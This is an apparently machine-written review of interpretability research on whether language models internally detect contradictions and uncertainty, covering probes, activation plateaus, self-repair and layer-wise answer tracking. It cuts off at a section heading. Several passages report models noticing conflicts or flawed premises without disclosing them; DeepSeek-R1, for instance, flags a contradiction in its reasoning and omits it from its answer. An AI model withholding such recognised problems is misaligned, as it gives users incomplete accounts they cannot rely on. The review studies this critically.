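Lee (2026), in *When Language Describes the Impossible*, looked for a trace of inconsistency in Gemma 3 4B, an open-weight Google model with 34 layers, using 17 families of five statements. One family contains a statement that an object is entirely red and not red at the same time, three rewordings of that statement, and a coherent control in which the object is red on one side only. Other families contain paradoxes such as "This sentence is false" or puzzles such as whether a ship remains the same ship after every plank is replaced. Gemma had to label each of the 85 statements as coherent, contradiction, paradox or underdetermined.

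Gemma gave the expected label for 47 of the statements (55%). It called 58 statements paradoxes, including half of the 24 direct contradictions and 8 of the 17 coherent controls. When Lee merged the three labels other than "coherent" into one, Gemma recognised 92.6% of the problematic statements but only 41.2% of the coherent ones. The average of these two rates, known as balanced accuracy, is 0.67.

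Lee then trained a linear probe at each depth to make the same two-way distinction from the hidden state of the prompt's last token. Balanced accuracy is at chance at the first depth, peaks at 0.79 at layer 18 and is 0.76 at the last depth. Lee kept each family together when splitting the data, so the probe couldn't succeed by recognising a reworded statement from its training set. A classifier using only prompt length scored 0.54, and classifiers using short sequences of words or letters scored 0.49 and 0.52. The peak remained statistically significant after a correction for testing 35 depths.

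The probe separates the two groups better than Gemma's own labels do, which suggests that some of the information doesn't reach the answer. But the probe was trained on the expected labels, while Gemma had only the instruction. That instruction also told Gemma to look for incoherence, so the result doesn't show that the signal forms when a user asks an ordinary question.

The 85 statements include no ordinary falsehoods, such as "Paris is in Italy", so this probe can't distinguish impossibility from falsehood. Finding separate directions for the two would require true, false and impossible statements about the same subjects. Lee also made no interventions. The study therefore supports only the claim that, in at least one small model, the middle layers contain information about coherence that generalises across 17 families of examples. Brown University's *Do AI language models ‘understand’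 the real world?* (2026) describes a comparison of commonplace, improbable and impossible events in several model families, including GPT-2 and Llama 3.2. But an event can be impossible without any two statements in the text contradicting each other.

The evidence is broader for maths and code tasks that have no valid answer, such as computing cot(−540°), which is undefined. In *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, Du and Hu (2026) found that across 11 models, a single direction in the hidden states separated impossible from answerable tasks with an average AUROC of 0.939 before the model wrote anything. Models could still give answers such as 0. These tasks break a formal rule but don't contain two conflicting statements, so they test an ability related to, but different from, recognising contradictions.

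### Two roles that cannot both be followed

In *Silent Arbitration*, Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026) tested how models handle conflicting instructions. Each system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a user's message, gave the model two opposed roles of equal authority, such as a buyer who wants to pay as little as possible and a seller who wants the highest price. The study used eight such pairs, 20 tasks per pair and five small to mid-sized models: Gemma 3 12B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The researchers worded the double role in three ways, presented the roles in both orders and sampled each answer three times, which comes to 14,400 answers. For each pair, they also asked the model directly, in a separate question, whether the two roles were compatible.

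When asked directly, the models acknowledged the conflict in 72% of their replies. In ordinary answers, they stated it in 22% of cases, mentioned some tension in another 36%, and gave no sign of it in the remaining 42%. One role prevailed in 45% of the ordinary answers, and 30% blended the two. Of the blended buyer-and-seller answers, 62% leaned towards the buyer.

Lee and colleagues conclude that the models often recognise a conflict without disclosing it. The gap between 72% and 22% overstates how often this happens, because the two figures use different thresholds. The 72% includes any reply to the direct question that described the roles as incompatible or in tension, while the 22% includes only ordinary answers that explicitly stated a conflict. Adding ordinary answers that mention some tension raises the 22% to 58%.

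Another language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, scored the responses. On a sample of 120, agreement between pairs of candidate judges averaged 0.72 on stated conflicts and 0.67 on mentions of tension (1 is perfect, 0 is chance). All eight pairs of roles are opposed, so the study doesn't show whether the models would also call compatible roles incompatible. The models were also prompted to answer as a single person, which discourages them from stepping out of the role to comment on it.

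*ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of conflicting writing instructions, also includes compatible ones. The researchers started with 100 instructions without conflicts and made 864 versions with one conflict each, such as a request for an email with exactly five sentences and at least ten. They asked models whether each instruction contained a conflict and scored the answers by F1, which combines the share of reported conflicts that are real with the share of real conflicts that the model reports. GPT-4o scored 84.9% and Claude 4.5 Sonnet 87.3%, while a model that always reported a conflict would score about 67%. When the researchers asked the models to carry out instructions with one or two conflicts each, GPT-4o replied without mentioning a conflict in 97.5% of cases, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet alerted the user in 45%.

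Both studies show that models can identify conflicts they often don't mention. Neither study shows that a model detected the conflict during the task, because the evidence of recognition comes from a different prompt. A model that finds a contradiction when told to look for one may never check for it while writing an email.

### Noticed in the reasoning, missing from the answer

Written reasoning provides more direct evidence, because it comes from the same run as the answer. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, gave the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 a problem about knitting. In the problem, a skein of yarn is 364 yards long, Mariah used a quarter of a skein, and her grandmother used half, but Mariah is also said to have used 182 yards. A quarter of a skein is 91 yards, so the two used 273 yards in total by the first statement about Mariah and 364 by the second.

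In its reasoning, R1 rechecks the numbers several times, writes that they contradict each other, and then treats the quarter as a distraction. Its final response gives 364 yards and describes Mariah's 182 yards as half a skein, without mentioning the quarter stated in the problem.

The problem is one of 1,200 with deliberate flaws. Half have premises that contradict each other, and the other half have a mistake in a worked solution. Another model, o3-mini, judged whether each answer pointed out the flaw. The table gives the results for six of the 15 models, and its figures for the change in answer length cover only the easiest problems.

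| Model | Reported the flaw unprompted | Reported it when told to check | Unprompted answer length, flawed ÷ sound problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 11.0% | 57.4% | 1.12 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 40.5% | 68.8% | 1.75 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19.6% | 67.7% | 2.71 |
| o3-mini | 14.4% | 73.2% | 3.90 |
| o4-mini | 4.0% | 74.2% | 2.36 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 38.2% | 77.9% | 1.49 |

Li and colleagues suggest that o3-mini and o4-mini also detect flaws internally without reporting them. The rates fit that explanation, but a model that checks the premises only when told to would produce the same rates. Although the longer answers indicate that the flaws affected the models' work, a failed calculation can lengthen the reasoning even if the model never identifies the flaw. To find out how common R1's behaviour is, one would have to count how often a flaw is mentioned in the reasoning but not in the final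 answer.

Once R1 had selected 182 yards, it probably gave 364 a probability close to 1. Any uncertainty would therefore have to appear in the probabilities of earlier tokens, where R1 was selecting between the two quantities.

### When models miss the contradiction

Models often fail to detect contradictions even when that is their only task. Gokul, Tenneti and Nakkiran (2025), in *Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems*, tested models as checkers for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software fetches documents and adds them to the prompt. They built 1,867 sets of documents, 700 of them without contradictions, and asked the models whether the documents contained conflicting information, yes or no. The table shows how often each model reported two kinds of contradiction, averaged over two runs.

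| Model and prompt | Between two documents | Within one document |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet, direct answer | 56.7% | 21.0% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, step by step | 83.1% | 45.4% |
| Claude 3 Haiku, direct answer | 5.7% | 2.3% |
| Claude 3 Haiku, step by step | 64.0% | 20.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, direct answer | 89.0% | 33.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, step by step | 48.8% | 2.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, direct answer | 2.0% | 0.7% |
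| Llama 3.1 8B, step by step | 39.3% | 22.5% |

False alarms were much rarer than misses. When Claude 3 Sonnet reasoned step by step, 95% of its yes answers were correct, but it found only 57% of the contradictions. Only two of the eight combinations in the table were more accurate overall than answering yes to every set, which would have been correct for 62.5% of them.

Human annotators recognised 84 of 100 sampled contradictions of these two kinds, so faulty examples can't explain most of the misses. The wording of the question may explain some of the gap between the columns. The question refers to "the documents", so a model that detected a contradiction within one document might still answer no because the documents agreed with each other. All four models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

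A model's probabilities can also differ between contradictory and consistent sets when its text answers miss the contradictions. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.4 for every contradictory set and 0.1 for every consistent one. It answers "no" every time, yet its probabilities separate the two groups with an AUROC of 1. Gokul and colleagues recorded only the answers, so their results can't distinguish this case from a model on which contradictions have no effect.

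Newer open-weight models also did poorly on contradictory premises. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026) gave 16 models a chain of five rules, from "if X0 then X1" to "if X4 then X5". The prompt also stated that X0 is true and X2 is false, then asked whether X5 is true. Since X0 and the rules imply that X2 is true, the premises contradict each other, and only "Indeterminate" counted as correct. Seven instruction-tuned models, which answer with little or no written reasoning, scored between 0 and 0.3%. Nine reasoning models scored between 7.5% and 72.5%. Without a contradiction, most of the 16 followed chains of 128 rules with few or no errors.

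These scores don't prove that the models failed to detect the contradiction. By the principle of explosion, both "True" and "False" follow from the premises. Islam and colleagues note that their prompt didn't include an instruction to answer "Indeterminate" when premises conflict. Their scoring program reads only the last answer label, so a reply that pointed out the contradiction and then concluded "True" would count as a failure.

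### Disclosure without lower confidence

None of these studies reports the probabilities of the models' answers, so the third failure remains untested. A model could write "The leaflet contradicts itself, but the museum is open on Mondays" and give "open" a probability of 0.99. A reader would see the warning, but software that relies on the answer's probability would treat the answer as nearly certain. A high probability for the warning itself would be appropriate, because the leaflet does contradict itself.

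Researchers could measure this with the existing material. Islam and colleagues asked models for one of three words, and the models' weights are public, so anyone can compute the probability of each word. One model might assign "True", "Indeterminate" and "False" probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 (entropy 1.08), and another might assign 0.99, 0.005 and 0.005 (entropy 0.06). Both would answer "True" and get the same score. For Gemma, Lee saved the last layer's hidden state, which is enough to compute the probability of each label. Researchers could then check whether a stronger signal at layer 18 goes with a lower probability for "coherent".

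## How later layers damp small changes in the hidden state

The probes that detected incoherence in Gemma and conflict in Llama did best near the middle of the network, which left 16 or more layers to process the hidden state before the model answered. To find out how much of a small change survives that many layers, researchers have altered a model's computation at one point and measured what remains of the alteration near the output. These experiments all use ordinary text rather than contradictory input.

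### Flat stretches and sudden jumps

The basic experiment runs the model twice. The first run stores A, the last token's hidden state after an early layer. The second run replaces A with an altered vector X and leaves the remaining layers unchanged. The response to the change is the distance ‖F(A) − F(X)‖, where F maps the early hidden state to the final one. If the remaining layers were linear, doubling the change would double the response. Heimersheim and Mendel's *Interim research report* (2024) reported that in GPT-2 the response stays almost flat for small changes, which they called an activation plateau, and rises steeply only beyond a certain size.

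Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, studied the same effect by moving from one text's hidden state to another's:

X = A + α(B − A), with α running from 0 to 1

In one pair, A comes from "The house at the end of the street was very", which Qwen2-0.5B continues with "quiet". B comes from the same text ending in "was in" instead of "was very", which the model continues with "a". As α grows, the output hardly changes at first, jumps somewhere in the middle, and then hardly changes again. The difference between the logits of the two continuations follows a similar curve, so the jump also appears in the model's predictions. Janiak and colleagues conclude that the space of hidden states divides into stable regions, and that the output changes little inside a region but a lot at its border. For texts that mean nearly the same,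 such as "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the curve is close to a straight line, which they take as a sign that both lie in the same region.

Training creates this pattern. In tests on 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token prompts, untrained OLMo models produced nearly straight curves, and steeper jumps appeared as training went on. The jumps were also steeper in larger models, across sizes from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models reportedly show similar results, but Gemma is an exception.

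A flat stretch may occur because later blocks cancel a small change, or because they leave it unchanged while enlarging a big one many times over. Janiak and colleagues plot the response as a share of the full distance between the two outputs, so their curves look the same in both cases.

Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus*, recorded the curve at every layer of GPT-2 Large and found that each layer flattens the plateaus a little more and sharpens the jump between them. In a toy rule that shows how these small effects add up, every layer replaces x, the position between A (0) and B (1), with 3x² − 2x³.

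| Starting position | After one layer | After two layers | After three layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.003 |
| 0.4 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.80 |

A change of 0.2 shrinks to half its size after one layer and about 1% after three, while a change of 0.6 grows. Most of these experiments make their changes at the first or second layer, so a conflict signal that forms at layer 14 passes through fewer layers and may be damped less. Janiak and colleagues saw this in Qwen2-1.5B, where the curve was smoother when they intervened after layer 7 instead of layer 1, but still had a clear jump.

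Shinkle and Heimersheim also looked for the part of the network that causes the plateaus by holding the output of either the attention blocks or the feed-forward blocks constant while they moved from A to B. The plateaus remained when they held the attention outputs constant but vanished when they held the feed-forward outputs constant. A version of GPT-2 Large without layer normalisation had almost the same plateaus as the original, so normalisation isn't necessary for them, though they note that other parts of that network may have learned to take over its role.

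### Which directions are damped less

There is a theoretical reason to expect later layers to damp small changes in some directions more than in others, so the size a conflict signal needs to have any effect may depend on its direction. Researchers commonly assume that a language model represents more features than its hidden state has entries, which is called superposition. The features' directions then have to overlap, so each active feature also produces a faint, false reading of others. A network that computes with such features has to suppress the false readings and let the real ones through.

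Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested this prediction. They rotated the hidden state towards a chosen direction without changing its length:

a(α) = cos(α)·a + sin(α)·‖a‖·u

Here a is the original hidden state, α is now an angle, and u is the part of the chosen direction at right angles to a, scaled to length 1. Because the length of the hidden state stays fixed, any response must come from the change in its direction. A rotation of 30 degrees moves the hidden state by about half its length, so the changes are not tiny.

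The researchers made the change at layer 2 and measured the response at the second-to-last layer (layer 40 in their main model, Gemma-2-9B). They did this for 30 five-token snippets of web text and took the median response. The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest rotation at which this median exceeds a threshold. For each pair of directions, they set the threshold at half the highest response the weaker direction could produce.

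The study's best candidates for features are contrastive directions, made by averaging the difference between matched prompts such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". The 33 directions cover 14 concepts, 10 human languages and 9 programming languages. Rotating the hidden state far enough towards one of them changes the text the model produces. After a 30-degree rotation towards poverty, Gemma continued "The other day I met someone who" by describing a man too poor to buy food.

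A direction that breaks the plateau early isn't necessarily a feature, since sensitivity can vary for other reasons. Heimersheim had learned this from the GPT-2 work, where directions towards other real hidden states seemed to move the output more than random ones did. A later edit to the *Interim research report* says that he became less confident in this result, because much of the difference may have come from the choice of baseline. The 2026 study therefore compares two directions with mixtures of the two. Let x and y be the size of the push along each direction, measured in units of the push that breaks the plateau along that direction alone. The plateau then breaks where:

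xᵖ + yᵖ = 1

If p is 2, only the total size of the push matters, and an even mixture of two directions leaves the plateau at the same size as either direction alone. If p is larger, the mixed push must be larger to leave the plateau, so the network responds more readily to the pure directions. With p = 2, the network could be especially sensitive to at most as many directions as the hidden state has entries, which is too few for features in superposition. The last column of the table is calculated from the average p.

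| Directions | Average p (95% interval) | Extra push an even mixture needs |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 (2.29–2.62) | 6.2% |
| Most active features of a sparse autoencoder | 2.28 (2.14–2.47) | 4.3% |
| MELBO (found by searching for a large response) | 2.21 (2.01–2.42) | 3.3% |
| Differences between randomly paired texts | 2.05 (2.00–2.10) | 0.8% |
| Main axes of variation in ordinary text (PCA) | 2.03 (1.94–2.12) | 0.5% |
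| Random | 2.03 (2.00–2.07) | 0.5% |

The differences between randomly paired texts are the most demanding control, because they are built in the same way as the contrastive directions and share the statistics of real hidden states but carry no consistent meaning. As the researchers gradually turned the contrastive directions towards random ones, p fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2.0. The result for contrastive directions also held in five other models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, for interventions as late as layer 20, and when the researchers measured the response by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between output distributions. Across these variations, the average p stayed between 2.24 and 2.63.

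The preference for feature directions is consistent but small. A mixture of two features needs only about 6% more push than either feature alone. The true preference may be stronger, because the candidate directions probably match the model's own features only roughly. In a toy network with known features, p was between 3 and 3.4, which corresponds to 12 to 15% more push. When the directions were moderately misaligned, p dropped to between 2.3 and 2.6.

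For a conflict signal, differences in response between directions may matter more than the exponent p, which does not reflect them because it measures each direction in units of its own breaking point. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measured the response by its effect on the output distribution and found that the most responsive directions produced up to about 70 times the response of the least responsive ones. A conflict direction could lie anywhere in this range. One of the 14 concepts in the study is called Certainty, but the published results pool it with the others.

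Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also discuss whether plateaus reflect error correction. The plateaus could instead come from a general robustness that the network learns in training, or from a tendency to pull unusual hidden states back towards the kind that real text produces. The measured preference for some directions would remain under either explanation. But in preliminary tests, a high p didn't guarantee that a direction behaved like a feature.

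### Following an injected vector

Plateau experiments mostly compare the start and the end of the network. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, followed a change through the layers in between. They took vectors for concepts such as origami or betrayal, scaled each to length 1 and added it, at various strengths, to the hidden states of one sentence in a prompt. The model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers. At every later layer, they measured how much of the vector v was left:

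remaining amount = (h_injected − h_baseline)·v / ‖v‖

The amount of the injected vector left in the hidden state decays roughly exponentially, so each layer removes a similar fraction of what the previous one left. Hahami and colleagues show the decay as a curve and don't state a rate. A loss of 10% per layer would leave 35% after ten layers, and a loss of 20% would leave 11%. The hidden state also turns back towards the direction it has without the injection. Later blocks could cause that turn just by adding a lot of other content. But the remaining amount is an absolute quantity, which can shrink only if later blocks subtract some of the injected vector, so its decay is more direct evidence of cancellation than a plateau is.

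The researchers also asked the model which of ten sentences in its prompt contained the injected "thought". After an injection at layer 2 with a strength of 5, the model was right 88% of the time, compared with 10% by guessing. For injections at layer 11 or later, its accuracy was at chance or below. In a second task, the model had to say which of two sentences had received the stronger injection, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Its accuracy was 83% for injections at layer 3, but averaged 47% for layers 15 to 30.

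Hahami and colleagues attribute the failure of late injections partly to the decay. But this failure doesn't fit well with exponential decay, because a vector injected at layer 20 passes through fewer layers than one injected at layer 2 and should reach the output less diminished. They also argue, more convincingly, that the model needs many layers to turn a disturbance into an answer and that a late injection leaves too few. They injected a vector at layer 2 in a five-sentence version of the task, where guessing would be right 20% of the time. The logit lens gave the right answer 28% of the time at layer 4, 60% at layer 12 and 72% at layer 20.

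The injected vector faded over the same layers in which the correct answer emerged. A signal can therefore fade along its original direction because the network is converting it into something else, and still determine the output. The late decline of the conflict probes is compatible with this.

A simpler test in the same study shows that an injection can change the model's confidence without the model detecting anything. When the researchers asked the model whether it had noticed an injected thought, the strongest injection at layer 0 moved the answer margin by 3.19 towards YES, from a baseline of −3.96. That shift raises the probability of YES, out of the two answers, from about 0.02 to 0.32, so the model would still answer NO but with much less confidence. The same injection moved the margin by 3.22 on questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment, so the loss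 of confidence would have nothing to do with the question.

### When later components make up for a loss

Networks also partly compensate when a researcher removes something instead of adding it, which is known as self-repair. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, tested this on a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family with 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced the output of one attention block with its output on a different prompt, which removes that block's support for the answer. A later attention block then often contributed more than before. Some later feed-forward blocks, which normally lower the top answer's logit, lowered it less because there was less support to counteract. In the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, these two changes restored about 70% of the lost logit.

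Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads instead of whole blocks, on general text and in several families of models. They found that self-repair is incomplete on average and varies widely from token to token, sometimes restoring more than was lost. Part of it needs no reaction from any block. Before the logits are computed, final normalisation divides the hidden state by a scale S that is proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the vector, so the new scale S′ is smaller and everything that remains counts for more:

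change in logit = (S/S′ − 1)·logit + (S/S′)·(change in the head's own contribution)

Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, the removed head contributed 0.5 of it, and S/S′, the ratio of the normalisation scale before removal to the scale after, is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21, less than half of what the head contributed. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that normalisation repairs around 30% of a head's direct contribution.

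Self-repair is another reason why deleting a conflict signal can fail to show that the output depends on it. But both papers measured the logit of a single token, so they don't show whether a network would also restore a missing sign of contradiction.

### From an artificial change to a real contradiction

Later layers may remove a faint conflict signal as noise before it can affect the answer. The experiments are consistent with this, but there are good reasons not to assume it.

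When the museum's leaflet contradicts itself, the conflict signal is part of the hidden state the model computes for that leaflet, rather than a disturbance of some other state. The plateau surrounds the state that already contains the signal. If this state and the one for a matched consistent leaflet fall into the same stable region, the model will give nearly the same output distribution for both. Even a modest difference between the two states could change the output sharply if a border runs between them.

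Plateaus also seem to depend on starting from a hidden state that the model produced itself. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) found no plateaus around hidden states built from sparse autoencoder features. Rushing and Nanda likewise warn that an intervention can create internal states that no text would produce, and that a network may behave erratically in those states. The damping of an injected origami vector may therefore be weak evidence of how the network handles a state it reached by reading.

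Later layers can also renew a real signal, whereas an injected vector enters only once. The leaflet's two conflicting statements stay in the prompt, so attention heads in every later layer can read their tokens again and add the signal back to the hidden state. Later blocks could therefore cancel part of the signal at each layer without ever eliminating it.

A conflict signal may still fail to reach the output. Plateaus exist along meaningful directions too, so even a change along a direction the network uses must be large enough to have much effect. And if training did little to reward lower confidence when a text contradicts itself, the later layers may not respond to the signal at all.

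An experiment could decide between these possibilities by changing the signal in steps, starting from its natural size. Suppose a probe direction at layer 14 has an average value of 4 on contradictory leaflets and 1 on matched consistent ones. The researcher would pick pairs on which the model gives the same answer, so that the direction can't just represent the answer. They would lower the value from 4 to 1 in the contradictory run, leave the text and the rest of the hidden state unchanged, and record the entropy and the answer margin at the output. Raising the value from 1 to 4 in the consistent run should have the opposite effect. Repeating both with changes of half, twice and four times this size would show how large a change must be before the output responds. As a control, the researcher would make equally large changes along differences between randomly paired texts.

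The researcher would also need to run each test twice, once changing the value only at layer 14 and once holding it at the new level in every later layer. If only the sustained change affects the output, the later layers are rebuilding the signal from the text. If a single change of natural size raises the entropy of the consistent run and lowers that of the contradictory one, and the control has neither effect, the signal reaches the output and the model uses it. If the output responds only at four times the natural size, the changes caused by ordinary contradictions stay within the plateau.

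## Right and wrong answers followed layer by layer

Researchers can also study how a model handles uncertainty without altering its hidden states, by tracking an answer's probability from layer to layer. If uncertainty changed how the model reaches an answer, an uncertain answer might become the most probable one at a later layer than a certain answer would. Kim, Yoo and Oh (2025) looked for this difference in *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics*, treating right answers as certain and wrong answers as uncertain. They did not test contradictory input.

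### The same jump for right and wrong answers

The study covers five open-weight models with 7 to 13 billion parameters and multiple-choice questions from 11 datasets. After every layer, Kim and colleagues used the tuned lens to turn the hidden state into logits and applied the softmax to the answer letters alone. They then tracked the probability of the letter that ranks first after the last layer across all layers, averaging separately over right and wrong answers.

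In each model, the average probability of the final answer rises abruptly at similar layers for right and wrong answers. After the rise, it stays lower for wrong answers. The output therefore reflects errors to some extent, more in how high the probability is than in when it rises.

The method may make the two groups look more alike than they are. The tuned lens may miss a sign of doubt that later layers don't use. It is also used to track only the answer letters. A network could rank "gloves" above "a falcon" for several layers before it converts that ranking into the letter B. The jump may partly reflect this conversion, which could happen at the same layer for every question.

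### Prediction depth

Prediction depth, a measure from earlier work on image classifiers, is the earliest layer from which the final answer stays ranked first. If B leads at layer 18, C at layer 19 and B from layer 20 onwards, the prediction depth is 20.

Wrong answers tend to have slightly greater prediction depth. Kim and colleagues report that 97% of the correlations between error and depth are positive and that 80% are below 0.3. In their table, however, 81 of the 85 correlations are positive (95%) and 58 are below 0.3 (68%). On either count, the relationship is consistent but weak. The average correlation is 0.23 and the highest is 0.48.

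If right and wrong answers are equally common and prediction depth follows a normal distribution with the same spread in both groups, a correlation r corresponds to:

AUROC = Φ(√2·r / √(1 − r²))

The average correlation then gives an AUROC of 0.63, and the highest gives 0.78. Flagging answers that settle late would beat guessing, but on most datasets it would produce many false alarms.

Adding a passage to the question has no consistent effect on the correlation. For Llama-3-8B, the correlation falls from 0.48 to 0.22 on the science questions in SciQ, while for Vicuna-13B it rises from 0.13 to 0.41 on QASC, another science set. On the yes/no questions in BoolQ, the correlation is negative for both Mistral models when the question comes without a passage.

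### Wrong answers as a stand-in for uncertainty

A right answer may be a lucky guess, and a wrong one may be a confident misconception. Both blur the comparison between right and wrong answers. Suppose a model knows 40% of the answers to a set of four-option questions and guesses the rest. It gets 55% right, including 15% by luck. If known answers settle at layer 18 and guesses at layer 22, right answers settle at layer 19.1 on average and wrong ones at layer 22. The gap between right and wrong answers is then 2.9 layers, although the gap between known answers and guesses is 4. If the model knows only 10% of the answers, the gap between right and wrong answers shrinks to 1.2 layers.

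Kim and colleagues found that the gap in prediction depth tends to be larger on datasets where a model has a higher kappa, which is accuracy adjusted for chance. They see this as preliminary evidence that more competent models adapt their processing to uncertainty. Lucky guesses would produce the same trend without any adaptation, because right and wrong answers cannot differ on a dataset where the model guesses every time. In the example, kappa is 0.4 in the first case and 0.1 in the second. The trend was statistically significant in only two of the five models, neither of which was one of the two largest.

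Sorting answers by output probability would avoid the problem of luck, but the sorting itself would make the curves end at different heights. It might be better to sort them by how often the model changes its answer when someone rewords the question. Kim and colleagues call for tests that cover several levels of uncertainty and tests that account for errors on facts the model knows.

### Convergence and internal consistency

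Earlier studies gave more reason to expect a difference between the two groups. They start from the idea of iterative inference, in which each layer slightly improves a running prediction. Belrose and colleagues tested this by comparing what each layer adds to the hidden state with the gradient, the direction in which the prediction error grows fastest. At every layer, the addition pointed against the gradient, towards lower error, at least 95% of the time.

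Brothers, Tien and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Uncertainty in Transformer Inference*, asked whether this process differs when the answer is wrong. They had GPT-2 XL supply the last word of 330 English idioms. At each of the model's 48 layers, they used the logit lens to compute −log p(y), where y is the word the model finally predicts. The values for right and wrong completions separate visibly, and Brothers and colleagues conclude that the rate of convergence reflects uncertainty.

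Their main result, an AUROC of 0.92, doesn't test that conclusion because it uses only the last layer, where the measure is the negative logarithm of the output probability. The measure averages 0.43 for right completions and 1.91 for wrong ones, which corresponds to probabilities of about 0.65 and 0.15. Output probability therefore predicts errors well on these idioms, but the result doesn't show whether earlier layers would improve the prediction. Brothers and colleagues also note that the measure would miss confident errors. Some prompts contained only the first word of an idiom, so part of the uncertainty came from the prompt rather than the model.

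Xie, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Reasoning in Language Models with Internal Consistency*, did use the earlier layers. Their measure is the share of those layers whose leading answer under the logit lens matches the final one:

internal consistency = (number of earlier layers that match) / (L − 1)

Internal consistency means agreement between layers, so a document that contradicts itself could score high or low. The measure is related to prediction depth, but it also counts layers that match the final answer before the prediction settles. Suppose a 32-layer model's prediction settles on True at layer 20. If all earlier layers predict False, internal consistency is 12/31, or 0.39. If the earlier layers vary at random between True and False, it is about 0.69.

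Raw lens readings were too biased for this purpose. For Llama-2-7B on a set of logic puzzles, the second-to-last layer always gave "True" a probability above 90%, so Xie and colleagues rebalanced the two answers at each layer. They then sampled 40 lines of reasoning per question and took a vote over the answers, weighting each line by its internal consistency.

This changed average accuracy by −0.4 to +1.2 points across four models and two prompting styles, or +0.3 points on average, compared with weighting the votes by the gap in output probability between the two leading tokens. Learning a separate weight for each layer from 500 labelled examples per dataset raised the average gain to 1.6 points. Weights learned on one logic dataset worked almost as well on the others, which suggests that some layers are more informative than others across tasks.

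### Comparing every layer with every other

Badash, Belinkov and Freiman (2026), in *Between the Layers Lies the Truth*, compare hidden states without translating them into words. They apply a softmax to the numbers in each layer's hidden state and compute the Kullback–Leibler divergence between every pair of layers. For example, the softmax turns a two-number hidden state of (2, 0) into (0.88, 0.12). Its divergence from a layer with hidden state (1, 0) is 0.07, and from one with (0, 2) it is 1.52.

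The softmax only makes the layers comparable; its values are not probabilities of any event, and a few large entries can dominate the comparison. For Llama-3.1-8B, the result is a 32-by-32 map of 1,024 numbers, while a single hidden state has 4,096. A set of decision trees, trained on answers labelled right or wrong, turns the map into a probability that the answer is correct.

Badash and colleagues tested the maps on three models, comparing them mainly with linear probes on the hidden states. One of their metrics is the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises what share of flagged cases are genuine as a detector catches more of the genuine ones. The maps scored 1.4 to 1.8 points lower than the probes on the dataset used for training, but 1.0 to 2.9 points higher on other datasets. The maps also gave more accurate probabilities, measured by the squared difference between prediction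 and outcome. The most useful comparisons in Mistral-7B were between nearby layers, but comparisons between layers further apart also mattered in Qwen3-14B.

We don't know how much the maps improve on output probability, because Badash and colleagues left entropy and margin out of the comparison, saying that they take little compute but are brittle. The nearest substitute is LOS-NET, which learns from the model's output distributions. When training and testing both used the multi-step questions in HotpotQA, the maps scored 72.8 and LOS-NET scored 59.0. But this 14-point gain is weak evidence, because the published table gives LOS-NET the same scores for three different training sets, which is implausible for a trained classifier.

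### Three entropies at every layer

*TriLens* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) applies the logit lens to three vectors at each layer: the attention block's output, the feed-forward block's output and the residual stream. This gives a distribution over the vocabulary for each vector, and the method keeps only the distribution's entropy. A 32-layer model therefore yields 96 entropies per answer, and a small neural network learns to use them to separate right answers from wrong ones.

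The separate readings can contain information that is lost in their sum. If attention favours "Paris" and the feed-forward block favours "Lyon", each may have low entropy while the residual stream has high entropy. But the entropies don't record which word each block favours, so two blocks that strongly favour different words can have the same entropies as two that agree.

Across three models and four question-answering datasets, TriLens has an average AUROC of 0.91, compared with 0.68 for the average entropy of the output and 0.63 for perplexity. An appendix gives the TriLens average as 0.87. The gain over output entropy still looks large, but TriLens was trained on labelled examples from each dataset, while the two output scores had no training.

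| Score for Llama-3-8B | HotpotQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Output entropy, averaged over the answer | 0.666 | 0.593 |
| Residual entropy, last layer only | 0.864 | 0.834 |
| Residual entropy, all layers | 0.912 | 0.854 |
| All three entropies, all layers | 0.943 | 0.886 |

After the last layer, the logit lens gives the model's actual output distribution. The second row should therefore also measure output entropy, but at the positions TriLens uses rather than averaged over the answer. This change in positions accounts for most of the gain. The remaining 0.08 on HotpotQA and 0.05 on TriviaQA come from other layers, the separate blocks and training.

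Another reason for caution is that Yang and colleagues ran each model on answers supplied to it, so the wrong ones were not clearly the model's own errors. Wrong answers in a benchmark may differ from right ones in length or style. In Gemma-2-9B, the most informative single layer for two of the datasets was the second or third of 42. The model is unlikely to have checked a fact that early, so the signal there probably comes from the wording.

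### A score that needs no training

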